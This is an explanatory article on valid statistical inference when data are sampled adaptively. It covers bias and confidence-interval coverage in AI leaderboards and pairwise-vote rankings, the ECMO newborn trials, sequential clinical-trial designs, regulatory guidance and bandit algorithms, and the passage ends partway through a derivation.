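# Valid statistical inference from adaptively sampled AI preference and evaluation data

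## What goes wrong when the data decide what is sampled next

Adaptive sampling means choosing what to observe next based on outcomes already seen. Clinical researchers do it when they assign more of the later patients to the treatment that looks better so far. In AI evaluation, a website that ranks chatbots by public vote may mostly show visitors pairs of models whose order is still in doubt, and a tester on a budget may look for failures close to those already found. This can save a lot of money and time, but problems arise when someone then calculates an average and a margin of error as if the results were a simple random sample.

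Past results can affect the final numbers by influencing what evaluators sample, when they stop, which results they report, and which population the estimate describes. One leaderboard can have all four problems, and fixing one often does nothing to fix the others.

### Targets, naive estimates and coverage

The target, or estimand, is the fixed population quantity the analyst wants to know. For a chatbot, it might be the probability that users prefer its answer to a rival's, over a stated mix of prompts. Song, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs*, a systematic review of health research, strictly separate the target from the rule that allocates patients to treatments. This separation also helps in AI evaluation, because a win rate over a stated mix of prompts and opponents is the same number whichever comparisons the evaluator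 runs.

A naive estimate is an average or interval computed as if the data were an independent random sample of fixed size. It is valid when the data are such a sample.

Coverage is the share of repeated experiments in which a confidence interval contains the target. A "95%" interval whose true coverage is 80% misses the target four times as often as it should. Researchers can't measure coverage from a single dataset, so they have to establish it with a proof or a simulation. Of the 36 studies that Song and colleagues reviewed, coverage was relevant to 12, but only five measured it. Bias in the estimate was relevant to 35 and measured in eight. Statistical power, the chance of detecting a real difference, was measured in 26 of the 32 studies where it was relevant.

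### Three games

Suppose two models, A and B, each beat a fixed opponent half the time, so the win rate to be estimated is 0.5 for both. Each model plays one game, and the one that did better plays the third and last game, with a coin toss to settle ties. Each model's estimated win rate is its wins divided by its games.

| First results | Chance | Who plays the third game | A's expected average at the end |
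|---|---|---|---|
| A wins, B wins | 1/4 | A or B, by coin toss | 0.875 |
| A wins, B loses | 1/4 | A | 0.75 |
| A loses, B wins | 1/4 | B | 0 |
| A loses, B loses | 1/4 | A or B, by coin toss | 0.125 |

In the top row, for instance, A either sits out and keeps its average of 1, or plays again and averages that 1 with a game whose expected score is 0.5, which gives 0.75. The midpoint of these two outcomes is 0.875. The mean of the four rows is 0.4375 for A and, by symmetry, for B. Both are below the true win rate of 0.5, even though every game was fair.

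The shortfall arises because another game dilutes a lucky start more often than an unlucky one. After a win, A plays again three times in four, which lowers its expected average from 1 to 0.8125. After a loss, A plays again only one time in four, so its expected average rises from 0 to just 0.0625. The shortfall of 0.0625 is half the difference between the 0.1875 drop after a win and the 0.0625 rise after a loss.

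Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, solved this game for any pair of win rates, with ties going to the first model. If the true rates are $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the first model's average is off by $-\tfrac12\mu_1(1-\mu_1)\mu_2$ and the second's by $-\tfrac12\mu_2(1-\mu_2)(1-\mu_1)$. At 0.5 and 0.5 both formulas give −0.0625 again. At 0.9 and 0.8 the expected averages are 0.864 and 0.792, so the stronger model takes the bigger hit and a true gap of 0.10 shrinks to 0.072. One cannot count on the bias cancelling when two models are compared. (The direction is no accident of this game: Nie and colleagues proved it for a wide class of rules that favour whatever is ahead.)

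### Dividing by the propensity

A softer rule gives the third game to the leader with probability 0.9 and to the trailing model with probability 0.1, and still settles ties with a coin toss. Each model's expected average rises to 0.45, which is still too low, but this rule makes an exact correction possible.

The propensity is the probability, given the past, with which the sampler chose the item or pair it did choose. Inverse propensity weighting (IPW) divides each observation by its propensity, so that items the sampler favoured do not count for more. Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, write the estimate for option $w$ after $T$ steps as

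$$\hat Q(w)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\mathbf 1\{W_t=w\}}{e_t(w)}\,Y_t .$$

Here $W_t$ is the option sampled at step $t$, $Y_t$ is the outcome, and the indicator $\mathbf 1\{W_t=w\}$ is 1 if the sampler chose $w$ and 0 otherwise. The propensity $e_t(w)$ is the probability, given the past, that the sampler picks $w$ at step $t$. When it does, the outcome has mean $Q(w)$, the target. The expected value of the term is therefore $e_t(w)\times Q(w)/e_t(w)=Q(w)$, whatever happened earlier, so the average of these terms also has expectation $Q(w)$. This argument requires the divisor $T$ to be fixed in advance. The naive average divides instead by the number of times $w$ was played, which depends on the random outcomes the sampler has already seen.

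If we apply this to the third game alone, a win for A counts as $1/0.9\approx1.11$ if A was leading, 2 if the models were tied, and 10 if A was trailing. A loss by A or a game assigned to B counts as 0. When A trails, the expected value is $0.1\times0.5\times10=0.5$, and it is also 0.5 in the other two cases, so the estimate is exactly unbiased.

Weighting cannot correct the bias under the original rule, because the trailing model had no chance of a third game. Applying the formula anyway would give an expected estimate of 0.375, further from the truth than the naive 0.4375. An exploration floor prevents this problem by giving every item or pair a minimum propensity throughout data collection. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple way to set one. With $M$ possible choices, a preferred rule $\rho$ and a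 floor $\pi_{\min}$, sample choice $a$ with probability $\pi_{\min}+(1-M\pi_{\min})\rho(a)$. The 0.9/0.1 split follows from this formula with two choices, a floor of 0.1 and a rule that always selects the leader.

### Unbiased estimates with bad intervals

An unbiased estimate is right on average over many repetitions, but it can be far off in any single one. The third-game estimate for A equals 0 in 75% of runs, about 1.11 in 11.25%, 2 in 12.5% and 10 in 1.25%, and the runs where it equals 10 contribute a quarter of its expected value.

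Suppose an analyst repeats the whole three-game experiment 100 times and averages the 100 estimates. In about 28% of such studies, the value 10 never appears, and the average centres on roughly 0.38. The analyst computes the standard error from the same 100 estimates, so without the 10 it is also too small. The interval is therefore both too low and too narrow, and in these studies it misses 0.5 far more than 5% of the time.

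More data fixes that problem, because with enough repetitions the tens appear about as often as they should, but it doesn't fix everything. Hadad and colleagues simulated a trial of a million steps with two options whose outcomes had identical bell-shaped distributions. Each option had a 50% chance of being sampled at each step in the first half. In the second half, the option with the better average so far had a 90% chance. Over a million simulated trials, the naive average was biased downwards, as in the three games. IPW removed the bias, but its estimates did not follow a bell curve. If an option starts well, its propensity in the second half is 0.9 and its estimate varies little. If it starts badly, its propensity is 0.1, each weighted observation has nine times the variance it would have at 0.9, and the estimate varies much more. The distribution of estimates is therefore a mixture of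 a narrow curve and a wide one. A textbook interval assumes a single curve of predictable width, so a margin of error that suits one of these cases is wrong for the other.

Bibaut and Kallus (2024), in *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments*, trace the failure to that loss of predictability. The usual theorems guarantee an approximately normal distribution if the total variance of the terms settles to a known value, but under adaptive sampling that variance may depend on chance early results throughout the experiment. An exploration floor limits the problem by capping the weights, but the propensities also have to settle. Guo and Xu (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits*, show that some popular algorithms may never settle when their outcome model is wrong, and that intervals can then be invalid.

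In practice, the loss of coverage is often moderate. In simulations for an earlier version, *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2025), weighted 95% intervals mostly reached their stated coverage but fell to around 90% in some of the harder settings. Raising the minimum sampling probability improved coverage substantially.

### Stopping and reporting

Results can also bias an average through the decision to stop, even if the sampling itself follows a fixed timetable. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, consider an experimenter who alternates strictly between two options and quits at the first success of option one. If its true success rate is $\mu$, its expected average at that moment is $\mu\log(1/\mu)/(1-\mu)$. For a model that wins half its games, this is 0.69. (Stopping at the first failure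 has the opposite effect.)

Real evaluators seldom stop so crudely, but they do watch a ranking as votes come in and announce a leader once the gap looks convincing. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) points out that most statistical methods for ranking models assume a fixed evaluation budget and so do not protect against repeated looks at the data. Protection requires an anytime-valid method, whose error guarantee holds at every sample size simultaneously. One way to build such a method is with e-processes, which are running measures of evidence.

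Selective reporting also biases averages upward. In the original three games, the average of whichever model finishes on top has an expected value of 0.6875. The same games therefore understate, on average, a model chosen beforehand and overstate one chosen because it won. Shin and colleagues found that this pattern is general. Sampling that favours the leader lowers averages, while stopping after good results and picking the best model raise them, so the net bias can have either sign.

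Picking the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate the winner's performance, even without adaptive sampling. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) analysed a snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks, with 173 models, two of them tied for first place at 79.2%. They estimated that sampling luck had inflated the top score by 0.9 percentage points. In 2025 the top score on this benchmark rose 13 times, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of the increases were smaller than the estimated inflation. The estimate idealises the 500 tasks as random draws from a wider pool of similar tasks. IPW would not correct the inflation, because it comes from selecting the top score, and every propensity is already 1 when every model faces every task.

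### Which population the answer describes

The remaining problem needs a little more machinery. In a battle, a judge sees two models' answers to the same prompt and picks one. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe a public website, now called Arena, where the judges are visitors who type their own prompts and learn the models' names only after voting. To turn battles into a ranking, analysts usually fit the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model $i$ a strength score $\beta_i$ and sets

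$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_i-\beta_j)}} .$$

The chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give each side a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives the higher scorer a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Ernst Zermelo introduced the model in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952.

Fifty chatbots form 1,225 pairs, each with its own win probability, but the Bradley–Terry model has only 49 free parameters to describe them all. If real preferences do not fit this structure, the model is misspecified. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives rock-paper-scissors as the simplest example, since no set of scores can reproduce a cycle. It also notes that standard analyses implicitly assume that the choice of which items to compare is unrelated to their strength. A platform that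 deliberately seeks out close contests violates this assumption.

For example, suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and C beats A 70% of the time. If all three pairs meet equally often, the fitted scores are equal. If A and B meet more often than the other two pairs, A ranks first, C second and B last. If the extra battles are between B and C instead, B ranks first. More votes do not fix this, because each fit converges to the scores that best describe its own mix of battles. Sargent and colleagues make the general point that, under misspecification, different sampling policies can produce different scores and rankings from the same human preferences, however large the sample.

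The solution is to state the target first. By default, Chiang and colleagues estimate the Bradley–Terry scores that would fit best if every pair of models counted equally, so they weight each battle by the inverse of the probability that its pair was sampled. Weighting pairs equally is the analyst's choice. In *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) define the target directly from the win probabilities, before fitting anything, and show that there are several possible targets, including a model's unweighted average win rate against all the others. Different targets may rank the models differently.

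The mix of prompts affects ratings of this kind, as the choice of opponents does, because the ratings reflect average performance. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, simulated developers who kept adding whatever model would top the ratings. The new models became steadily more specialised in the skills that the starting prompts happened to over-represent. Dividing by a pair's propensity does not correct for the mix of prompts. On Arena, visitors choose the prompts, and the probabilities of their choices are unknown.

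## The 1985 newborn life-support trial and the methods of adaptive clinical trials

Clinical statisticians were arguing about adaptive sampling decades before people began ranking chatbots, and much of that argument goes back to a trial of twelve newborns at the University of Michigan. *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure* (Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues, 1985) reports the trial, which tested extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO). In ECMO, a machine drains the infant's blood, adds oxygen and pumps it back so the failing lungs can rest.

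### Twelve infants and an urn

The Michigan team chose infants it judged to have at least an 80% chance of dying under conventional treatment. It wanted a randomised comparison, but was reluctant to keep assigning infants to a treatment it expected to fail. As a compromise, it used the randomised play-the-winner rule, which works like drawing balls from an urn that starts with one ECMO ball and one conventional ball. For each infant, the statisticians draw a ball, assign that treatment and put the ball back. If the infant survives, they add a ball of the same type, and if the infant dies, they add one of the other type. Once the urn has gained ten balls of one type, the draws end and every later infant gets the treatment with the better results.

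The first infant drew ECMO and survived, so the urn then held two ECMO balls and one conventional ball. The second drew conventional treatment, which had a one-in-three chance, and died, bringing ECMO to three of the four balls. The next eight infants all drew ECMO and survived. Given those survivals, the chance of eight ECMO draws in a row was 27%. The urn had then gained ten ECMO balls, so two more infants received ECMO without a draw, and both survived. In total, all eleven infants on ECMO survived, and the one infant on conventional treatment died.

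Bartlett and colleagues wrote that the study "proves that ECMO improves survival". But only one infant received the control treatment, and that infant's death is compatible with almost any death rate, with an exact 95% interval from 2.5% to 100%. Their argument therefore depended mostly on comparison with past patients. Counting eight infants treated after the trial, they had 19 ECMO survivors in a row, which puts the survival rate above 78.5% with 99% confidence. They compared that figure with the much lower survival they remembered from before ECMO. Ware (1989), in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*, objected that they had published no data on those earlier patients and that the only control infant was the most severely ill in the study.

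The team later wished it had started with two or three pairs of balls, which would have helped a little. If ECMO saves 90% of infants and conventional treatment 10%, as the team expected, an urn that starts with one pair assigns an average of 2.6 of the first ten infants to conventional treatment. Starting with three pairs raises the average to 3.5. Extra balls slow the shift towards the better-performing treatment, but they don't set an exploration floor, because their share of the urn shrinks with every patient.

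### Four p-values from the same twelve infants

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as favourable to ECMO as the one that occurred, assuming the treatments are equally good. Calculating it requires a list of the results that could have occurred, and the statisticians could not agree on which results belonged on that list.

One approach is to rerun the randomisation. If treatment makes no difference, the second infant would have died and the other eleven would have survived whatever they drew, so only the draws are random. There are two ways for all eleven survivors to end up on ECMO. In the first, the infant who died is the only control, as happened, and the probability is

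$$\tfrac12\times\tfrac13\times\tfrac34\times\tfrac45\times\cdots\times\tfrac{12}{13}=\tfrac1{26}.$$

In the other, all twelve infants draw ECMO, which has probability 1/78. The total is 2/39, or 0.051, the same one-sided p-value that Ware quotes from the statistician L. J. Wei.

That calculation treats all twelve assignments as random draws. If the last two followed automatically from the stopping rule, as Bartlett and colleagues describe, the same count gives 2/33, or 0.061. Ware instead describes a trial with a fixed size of ten, and counting only the first ten infants gives 0.064. Even a correct method therefore needs an unambiguous record of the stopping rule.

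Other analysts would also hold the 11-to-1 split fixed, as they would a sample size. Among reruns of the urn with exactly one control, the sequence that occurred has 62% of the probability, because a death on conventional treatment makes a long run of ECMO draws likely. The p-value is then 0.62, which is no evidence of a difference between the treatments. Fisher's exact test, the textbook method for small tables, also fixes the split but ignores the urn, treating each of the twelve infants as equally likely to have been the control.

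| Held fixed | Assumed way of assigning treatments | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Twelve draws from the urn | 0.051 |
| Outcomes | Draws until the urn gains ten balls of one type, then automatic | 0.061 |
| Outcomes and the 11-to-1 split | Twelve draws from the urn | 0.62 |
| Outcomes and the 11-to-1 split | Every infant equally likely to be the control | 0.083 |

Colin Begg discussed the question in *Biometrika* in 1990, and other statisticians replied there. Wei, Smythe and colleagues (1990), in *Statistical Inference with Data-Dependent Treatment Allocation Rules*, found that exact methods that leave the split free do much better in small and moderate-sized adaptive trials than those that fix it. That seems right for this design, because the split is largely a consequence of the outcomes and fixing it discards most of the evidence. Fixing the split in an ordinary trial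 loses little information, since the split doesn't depend on which treatment is better.

Donald Berry, in a comment printed with Ware's article, objected to judging the trial by error rates of this kind, because they average over data that might have occurred but did not. He preferred a Bayesian analysis, which conditions on the observed data, so the assignment rule drops out of the calculation. With only one control patient, though, nearly all the information about conventional treatment has to come from historical records, and the analysis depends on past and present patients being comparable. Berry trusted the historical records and thought the evidence for ECMO was already ample.

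### The Harvard and British trials

Ware and colleagues at two Harvard hospitals did not think the 1985 trial provided enough evidence, and ran a second trial from 1986 to 1988. In 1982 and 1983, 11 of 13 infants with severe disease had died at those hospitals under conventional treatment. The new trial assigned infants in blocks of four, two to each treatment, until one treatment had four deaths. After that, every infant received the other treatment.

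In the randomised phase, four of ten infants died on conventional treatment and none of nine died on ECMO. In the second phase, all 20 infants received ECMO and one died. Fisher's test on the 19 randomised infants gives a p-value of 0.054. The block design had already assigned the next infant to ECMO. That infant survived, and including them lowers the p-value to 0.043. The planners had expected 80% of infants on conventional treatment to die, twice the observed rate.

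The trial's design also affected the confidence interval. Ware used a standard large-sample method and reported, with one-sided 95% confidence, that ECMO raised survival by at least 13.1 percentage points. Lin and Wei (1989), in *Comment*, recalculated this limit with an exact method that accounts for the design and got 3.5 points. They also simulated the standard method under the Harvard trial's rules. When the true survival rates were 80% and 20%, the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval fell below the true difference only 89.4% of the time, instead of the expected 97.5% or so.

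The decisive evidence came from a larger trial without adaptive allocation. The *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (1996) enrolled 185 infants from 55 hospitals and compared referral to an ECMO centre with continued conventional care. In the ECMO group 30 of 93 infants died, compared with 54 of 92 in the conventional-care group, a relative risk of 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.77). The trial's main outcome, death or severe disability at one year, was also less common in the ECMO group. This was a more demanding measure than the Michigan trial's, which was survival to hospital discharge. Three of the eleven ECMO survivors in the Michigan trial later died.

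The Michigan team was right about ECMO, but its trial had not persuaded enough people. Macrae and Field (2016) wrote in *Our study 20 years on* that the poor quality of the two early American trials had held back wider use of neonatal ECMO.

### Looking at the data more than once

The British investigators stopped recruiting early, on the advice of an independent committee that had been following the results. Repeated looks at the results raise the false-positive rate even when allocation never changes. In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the increase for an analyst who tests at the 5% level after each equal batch of data and stops at the first significant result. The chance of a false positive is 8.3% with two looks, 14.2% with five, 19.3% with ten and 32% with fifty.

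Group-sequential designs solve this by planning the looks and demanding stronger evidence at each. Stuart Pocock proposed using the same stricter threshold every time. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a threshold that is extremely strict at first and ends close to the usual one. For five equally spaced looks and a total false-positive rate of 5%, the two-sided thresholds are:

| Look | Pocock: stop if p is below | O'Brien–Fleming: stop if p is below |
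|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.0084 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.041 |

Pocock's rule stops a trial sooner than the O'Brien–Fleming rule when the effect is large. But the O'Brien–Fleming rule's significance threshold at the final analysis is almost the same as in a trial with no interim analyses, which is probably why trialists tend to like it.

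Both rules assume that the looks happen on schedule. Error spending, which Gordon Lan and David DeMets introduced in 1983, relaxes this. The planner decides in advance how much of the 5% the trial may have used at each fraction of its data collected. If the 5% is used at a constant rate, a look at 40% of the data may use 2%, and a second look at 70% may use another 1.5%. The planner can then reschedule looks, provided the results don't influence the timing. The method still needs a planned maximum sample size, so an evaluator who plans to collect votes indefinitely needs an anytime-valid method instead.

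A valid stopping rule does not make the average unbiased. Consider a trial with one look halfway. Let $\theta$ be the true effect, $s$ the standard error of the estimate from each half of the data, and $c$ the halfway estimate above which the trial stops. The average of all the data at the end is then too high by

$$\frac{s}{2}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{c-\theta}{s}\right),$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve. Suppose that the true effect is 14 percentage points, the standard error is 5, and the trial stops if the halfway estimate exceeds 14. Half of such trials stop early, and they report 18 points on average. The other half continue and report 12. The overall average is 15, one point too high.

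One correction finds the true effect that would produce the observed estimate on average, which is about 17.2 points for an estimate of 18. Another starts with the halfway estimate, which is exactly unbiased because every trial reaches that point, and uses the later data to reduce its variance. In trials that stopped early, neither correction lowers the estimate from 18 points to 14. An estimate can be unbiased over all trials and still be too high, on average, in those that stopped because their results looked good. The same reasoning suggests that the British relative risk of 0.55 may slightly overstate ECMO's benefit.

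### Changing the plan halfway

Besides choosing when to stop a trial, researchers sometimes want to enlarge it after a promising first stage or drop one of two doses. The FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline from an international council of drug regulators and companies, notes that enlarging a trial in response to the treatment effect seen so far can more than double the false-positive rate if the analyst then uses ordinary methods.

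A combination test avoids this by analysing each stage separately and fixing the weights beforehand:

$$Z=\sqrt{w}\,Z_1+\sqrt{1-w}\,Z_2 .$$

$Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are the test statistics from the two stages, with different patients in each, and $w$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the planner sets before the trial. If the treatment has no effect, $Z_2$ follows a standard bell curve whatever the first stage showed and however large the second stage became. $Z$ therefore also follows a standard bell curve, however the second stage was resized. The method loses some efficiency. If the planner gave the stages equal weight and the second grows to three times the size of the first, each second-stage patient counts only $1/\sqrt3$, or about 58%, as much as a first-stage patient. A trial that also picks the better of several treatments at the interim look needs a further correction for the number of treatments.

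### When the patients change during the trial

Changing the allocation is riskier when recovery rates also change during the trial. Suppose two treatments are equally good and 200 patients arrive in two waves of 100. In the first wave 30% recover, and in the second 60% do, perhaps because general care has improved. The trial splits the first wave evenly. Treatment A comes out slightly ahead by chance, so 90 patients in the second wave get A and ten get B. Ignoring that small lead, about 69 of A's 140 patients recover (49%) and 21 of B's 60 (35%). The 14-point gap arises entirely because a larger share of A's patients arrived in the second wave, and a larger trial with the same allocation would reproduce it.

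The simplest repair is to compare A with B within each wave and then average the two differences, both of which are zero here. Inverse propensity weighting also works if the trial recorded its propensities. Dividing each outcome by the probability of the treatment assigned (0.5, 0.9 or 0.1) gives an estimate of 45% for both treatments. Rerunning the randomisation with the outcomes kept in their original order gives a valid test, because every rerun contains the same trend. None of these methods helps when a period has no controls. If the treatments' relative merits also change over time, there is no single difference to estimate, and the analyst has to decide how much weight to give each period.

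The Harvard trial had this problem. Its second phase had no controls, and its infants were older at entry, averaging 34 hours compared with 20 hours for the earlier ECMO group. Fifteen of the 20 infants in the second phase had been transferred from other hospitals, compared with nine of the 19 in the randomised phase, and all four control deaths had been among transferred infants. Lin and Wei read this as a sign that sicker infants had entered the trial later, which would make ECMO look less effective than it was.

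### Is adaptive allocation worth the trouble?

*Statistical controversies in clinical research* (Thall, Fox and Wathen, 2015) argues that trials should usually not adapt their randomisation to favour the leading treatment. It compares several Bayesian rules that do this with equal randomisation and group-sequential stopping, using simulations of a 200-patient trial. The adaptive rules had less power and exaggerated the treatment effect, especially when the patients' prognosis drifted during the trial. They also carried a substantial risk that, after an unlucky start, many more patients would receive the worse treatment than the better one.

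Robertson, Villar and colleagues replied to such criticism in *Response-Adaptive Randomization in Clinical Trials* (2023). They argued that the critics had generalised from particular rules, and that other rules can keep power high and control the false-positive rate. Some theory supports them. *Efficient Randomized-Adaptive Designs* (2009) re-examines the ECMO trials and introduces a simple family of rules whose allocations vary as little as theoretically possible, which makes an extreme split like Michigan's less likely.

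At the death rates seen in the British trial, a play-the-winner urn would in the long run have sent about 65% of infants to ECMO. Had the trial used that split throughout, about seven fewer of its 185 infants would have died, and the standard error of the difference in death rates would have risen only from 7.1 to 7.4 percentage points. This calculation assumes that outcomes are known quickly and that there is no time trend. The second assumption is more likely to fail.

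The ethical reason for favouring the leader mostly disappears for an AI evaluator. Giving a weak model another hundred battles costs money and tries some visitors' patience, but no one dies as a result. Adaptive sampling therefore has to produce more precise answers for the same budget to be worth using.

### What regulators ask for and what evaluators can copy

The FDA, the American drug regulator, issued guidance on adaptive designs in 2019. *FDA´s Advice for Sponsors of Adaptive Design Clinical Trials* describes the guidance as covering principles for designing, running and reporting such trials, and the information companies should submit for review.

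The E20 draft covers similar topics for regulators internationally. It defines a design as adaptive only if the protocol specifies the possible changes before the trial begins. The protocol should state the number and timing of interim analyses, the rule for each change, the target of estimation and the method of analysis. Under the draft, the main estimate should have little or no bias, and intervals should have the intended coverage. The FDA draft identifies time trends as perhaps the most serious concern when allocation depends on outcomes. It suggests changing the allocation only once or a few times and combining the resulting stages with preset weights. It accepts tests that rerun the randomisation, but cautions that a trial analysed this way may have less power than one with fixed allocation. It discourages deterministic play-the-winner rules, under which anyone can predict the next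 assignment.

The council endorsed the draft E20 guideline for consultation in June 2025. Eglovitch (2026) reported in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* that companies generally welcomed the draft but objected to having to justify an adaptive design more thoroughly than a conventional one. E20 was still not final in mid-2026. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* lists only an annex on good clinical practice as newly adopted.

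People evaluating AI models can copy much of this directly, and often more cheaply than a hospital could. Before collecting data, they can publish the target, the sampling rule, the stopping rule and the analysis. Their software can log the probability of every available choice at each step, along with the random seed and the version of the rule. With that log, anyone can later apply inverse propensity weights or rerun the sampler. Readers of the Michigan trial, by contrast, must reconstruct its rule from conflicting descriptions. If the sampling probabilities change only between batches, and every model keeps some chance of selection in each batch, the analyst can also compare models within batches when the users or prompts change over time.

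Simulation is another practice worth borrowing from adaptive clinical trials. In its draft, the FDA asks planners who rely on simulations to run the proposed design many times under a range of plausible conditions, alongside a simpler benchmark design, and to report false positives, power, bias and coverage.

Trial sponsors also keep interim results from the people running the trial, because knowing them can change whom they enrol and how they treat patients. A public leaderboard can't fully do this, since much of its purpose is to show current scores. But an evaluator can still withhold the scores from a confirmatory round until the round ends.

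## Bandit experiments: when averages and intervals fail and how weighting repairs them

A multi-armed bandit is a repeated choice among options, called arms, whose average payoffs are unknown. At each step the experimenter draws one arm, sees an outcome and decides which arm to draw next. In an AI evaluation, the arms might be five candidate models, and the outcome might be whether a user liked the answer.

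Most bandit research is about minimising regret, the payoff lost by not drawing the best arm every time. An evaluator may instead want to know how good each model is, and a rule that keeps regret low can produce data that are hard to analyse.

### Three policies

A policy is the rule for choosing the next arm. Epsilon-greedy draws the arm with the highest average so far, except that with a small probability $\epsilon$ it picks one of the arms at random. With two arms and $\epsilon=0.1$, the leading arm's propensity is 0.95 and the other arm's is 0.05.

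The upper confidence bound policy (UCB) adds a bonus for uncertainty to each average and draws the arm with the highest total. A common version of the total is

$$\bar X_a+\sqrt{\frac{2\log T}{n_a}},$$

where $\bar X_a$ is arm $a$'s average so far, $n_a$ is its number of draws and $T$ is the planned length of the experiment. An arm with few draws gets a large bonus, so a bad start does not condemn it. Given the data, the choice involves no chance. One arm has a propensity of 1 and all the others have 0.

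Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, chooses each arm with a probability equal to the current Bayesian probability that it is the best. In practice, software draws one random value for each arm from the distribution of its plausible means and picks the arm with the highest value.

### The direction of the bias

Nie and colleagues proved that the average of any given arm at a fixed time is biased downward or unbiased if the policy meets two conditions. First, raising an arm's average must never make the policy less likely to draw it. Second, when the policy does not draw an arm, that arm's results must not affect which of the others it draws. The usual versions of all three policies meet both conditions.

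The bias can be large in short experiments. Nie and colleagues simulated two arms with true means of 1 and 0.75 and outcomes with a standard deviation of 1. After 8 or 16 draws, the averages were 0.25 to 0.32 too low, at least as much as the gap between the arms. A greedy policy, which always draws the arm with the highest average so far, still had a bias of −0.2 after 1,000 draws, because it can stop drawing a good arm for good after a few low outcomes. The bias nearly disappears in long experiments under epsilon-greedy.

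Shin and colleagues give an exact formula. If an arm has true mean $\mu$, final average $\hat\mu$ and $N$ draws, then

$$\mathbb E[\hat\mu]-\mu=-\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\mu,N)}{\mathbb E[N]} .$$

Every draw has mean $\mu$ whatever came before, so the arm's total has expectation $\mu\,\mathbb E[N]$. The total also equals $\hat\mu N$, so expanding the covariance of $\hat\mu$ and $N$ proves the formula. In the three games described earlier, the covariance is 0.09375 and the expected number of games is 1.5, and their ratio is the shortfall of 0.0625.

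The formula still holds when the stopping time depends on the results. In that case the covariance is often negative, because a run of good results ends the experiment early. Shin and colleagues simulated an experimenter who alternates between two arms and stops once a sequential test indicates that the first is better. The first arm's average was too high and the second's too low, so the experiment exaggerated the gap between them.

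Shin and colleagues also studied opposing biases in lil'UCB, a UCB variant for finding the best arm. The algorithm favours promising arms, stops when one arm has had a set multiple of the draws of all the others combined, and reports that arm. They proved that the upward bias from stopping and selecting always outweighs the downward bias from sampling. In their simulations, the net upward bias was largest when the best arm was far ahead, because the algorithm then stopped after fewer draws.

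### When two arms tie

The textbook confidence interval assumes that the standardised error, $\sqrt N(\hat\mu-\mu)$ divided by the standard deviation of the outcomes, follows a normal distribution. Under common bandit policies, this assumption can fail when two arms are equally good, however much data the experimenter collects. The interval can then be unreliable even if the bias in the average is small.

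Suppose an evaluator collects two large batches of equal size from two arms, splitting the first batch evenly and using Thompson sampling to split the second. Let $Z$ be the first arm's average minus the second's after the first batch, divided by the standard error of that difference. In a large batch the prior hardly matters, and the posterior probability that the first arm is better is approximately $\Phi(Z)$, the area under the standard normal curve to the left of $Z$.

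If the first arm is better, $Z$ grows with the batch size and the arm's share of the second batch approaches 100%, or whatever cap the evaluator has set. But if the arms tie, $Z$ is a random draw from the standard normal distribution at every batch size, so $\Phi(Z)$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The first arm might get 8% of the second batch in one run of the experiment and 71% in the next, and larger batches don't make its share more predictable.

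Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2020), in *Inference for Batched Bandits*, proved that in this two-batch design the standardised difference between the averages is not normally distributed when the arms tie, even if a floor keeps both propensities away from zero. They proved similar results for epsilon-greedy and for UCB run in batches.

Exact ties are rare, but near ties cause the same problem when the gap is small relative to its standard error. For any batch size, a small enough gap makes the normal approximation inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues simulated Thompson sampling over 25 batches, with propensities held between 0.05 and 0.95, and found that coverage fell below 95% when the gap was small compared with the noise. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, can also fail near a tie. This is a problem for model rankings, where near ties are common and adaptive sampling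 often concentrates on them.

### Stability, and why UCB has it

In 1982 Tze Leung Lai and Ching Zong Wei published a condition under which ordinary intervals remain valid after adaptive sampling. They worked with regression models, of which a bandit is a special case. For a bandit, the condition requires a non-random number $n_a^{*}$ for each arm, such that

$$\frac{n_{a,T}}{n_a^{*}}\to 1\quad\text{in probability, and}\quad n_a^{*}\to\infty ,$$

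where $n_{a,T}$ is the arm's number of draws after $T$ steps. In other words, someone who knew the true means could predict fairly accurately, before the experiment began, how often the policy would draw each arm. Such a policy is called stable.

The condition works because the error can be split into two factors:

$$\sqrt{n_{a,T}}\,(\hat\mu_a-\mu_a)=\sqrt{\frac{n_a^{*}}{n_{a,T}}}\times\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_a^{*}}}\sum_{t:\,W_t=a}\varepsilon_t .$$

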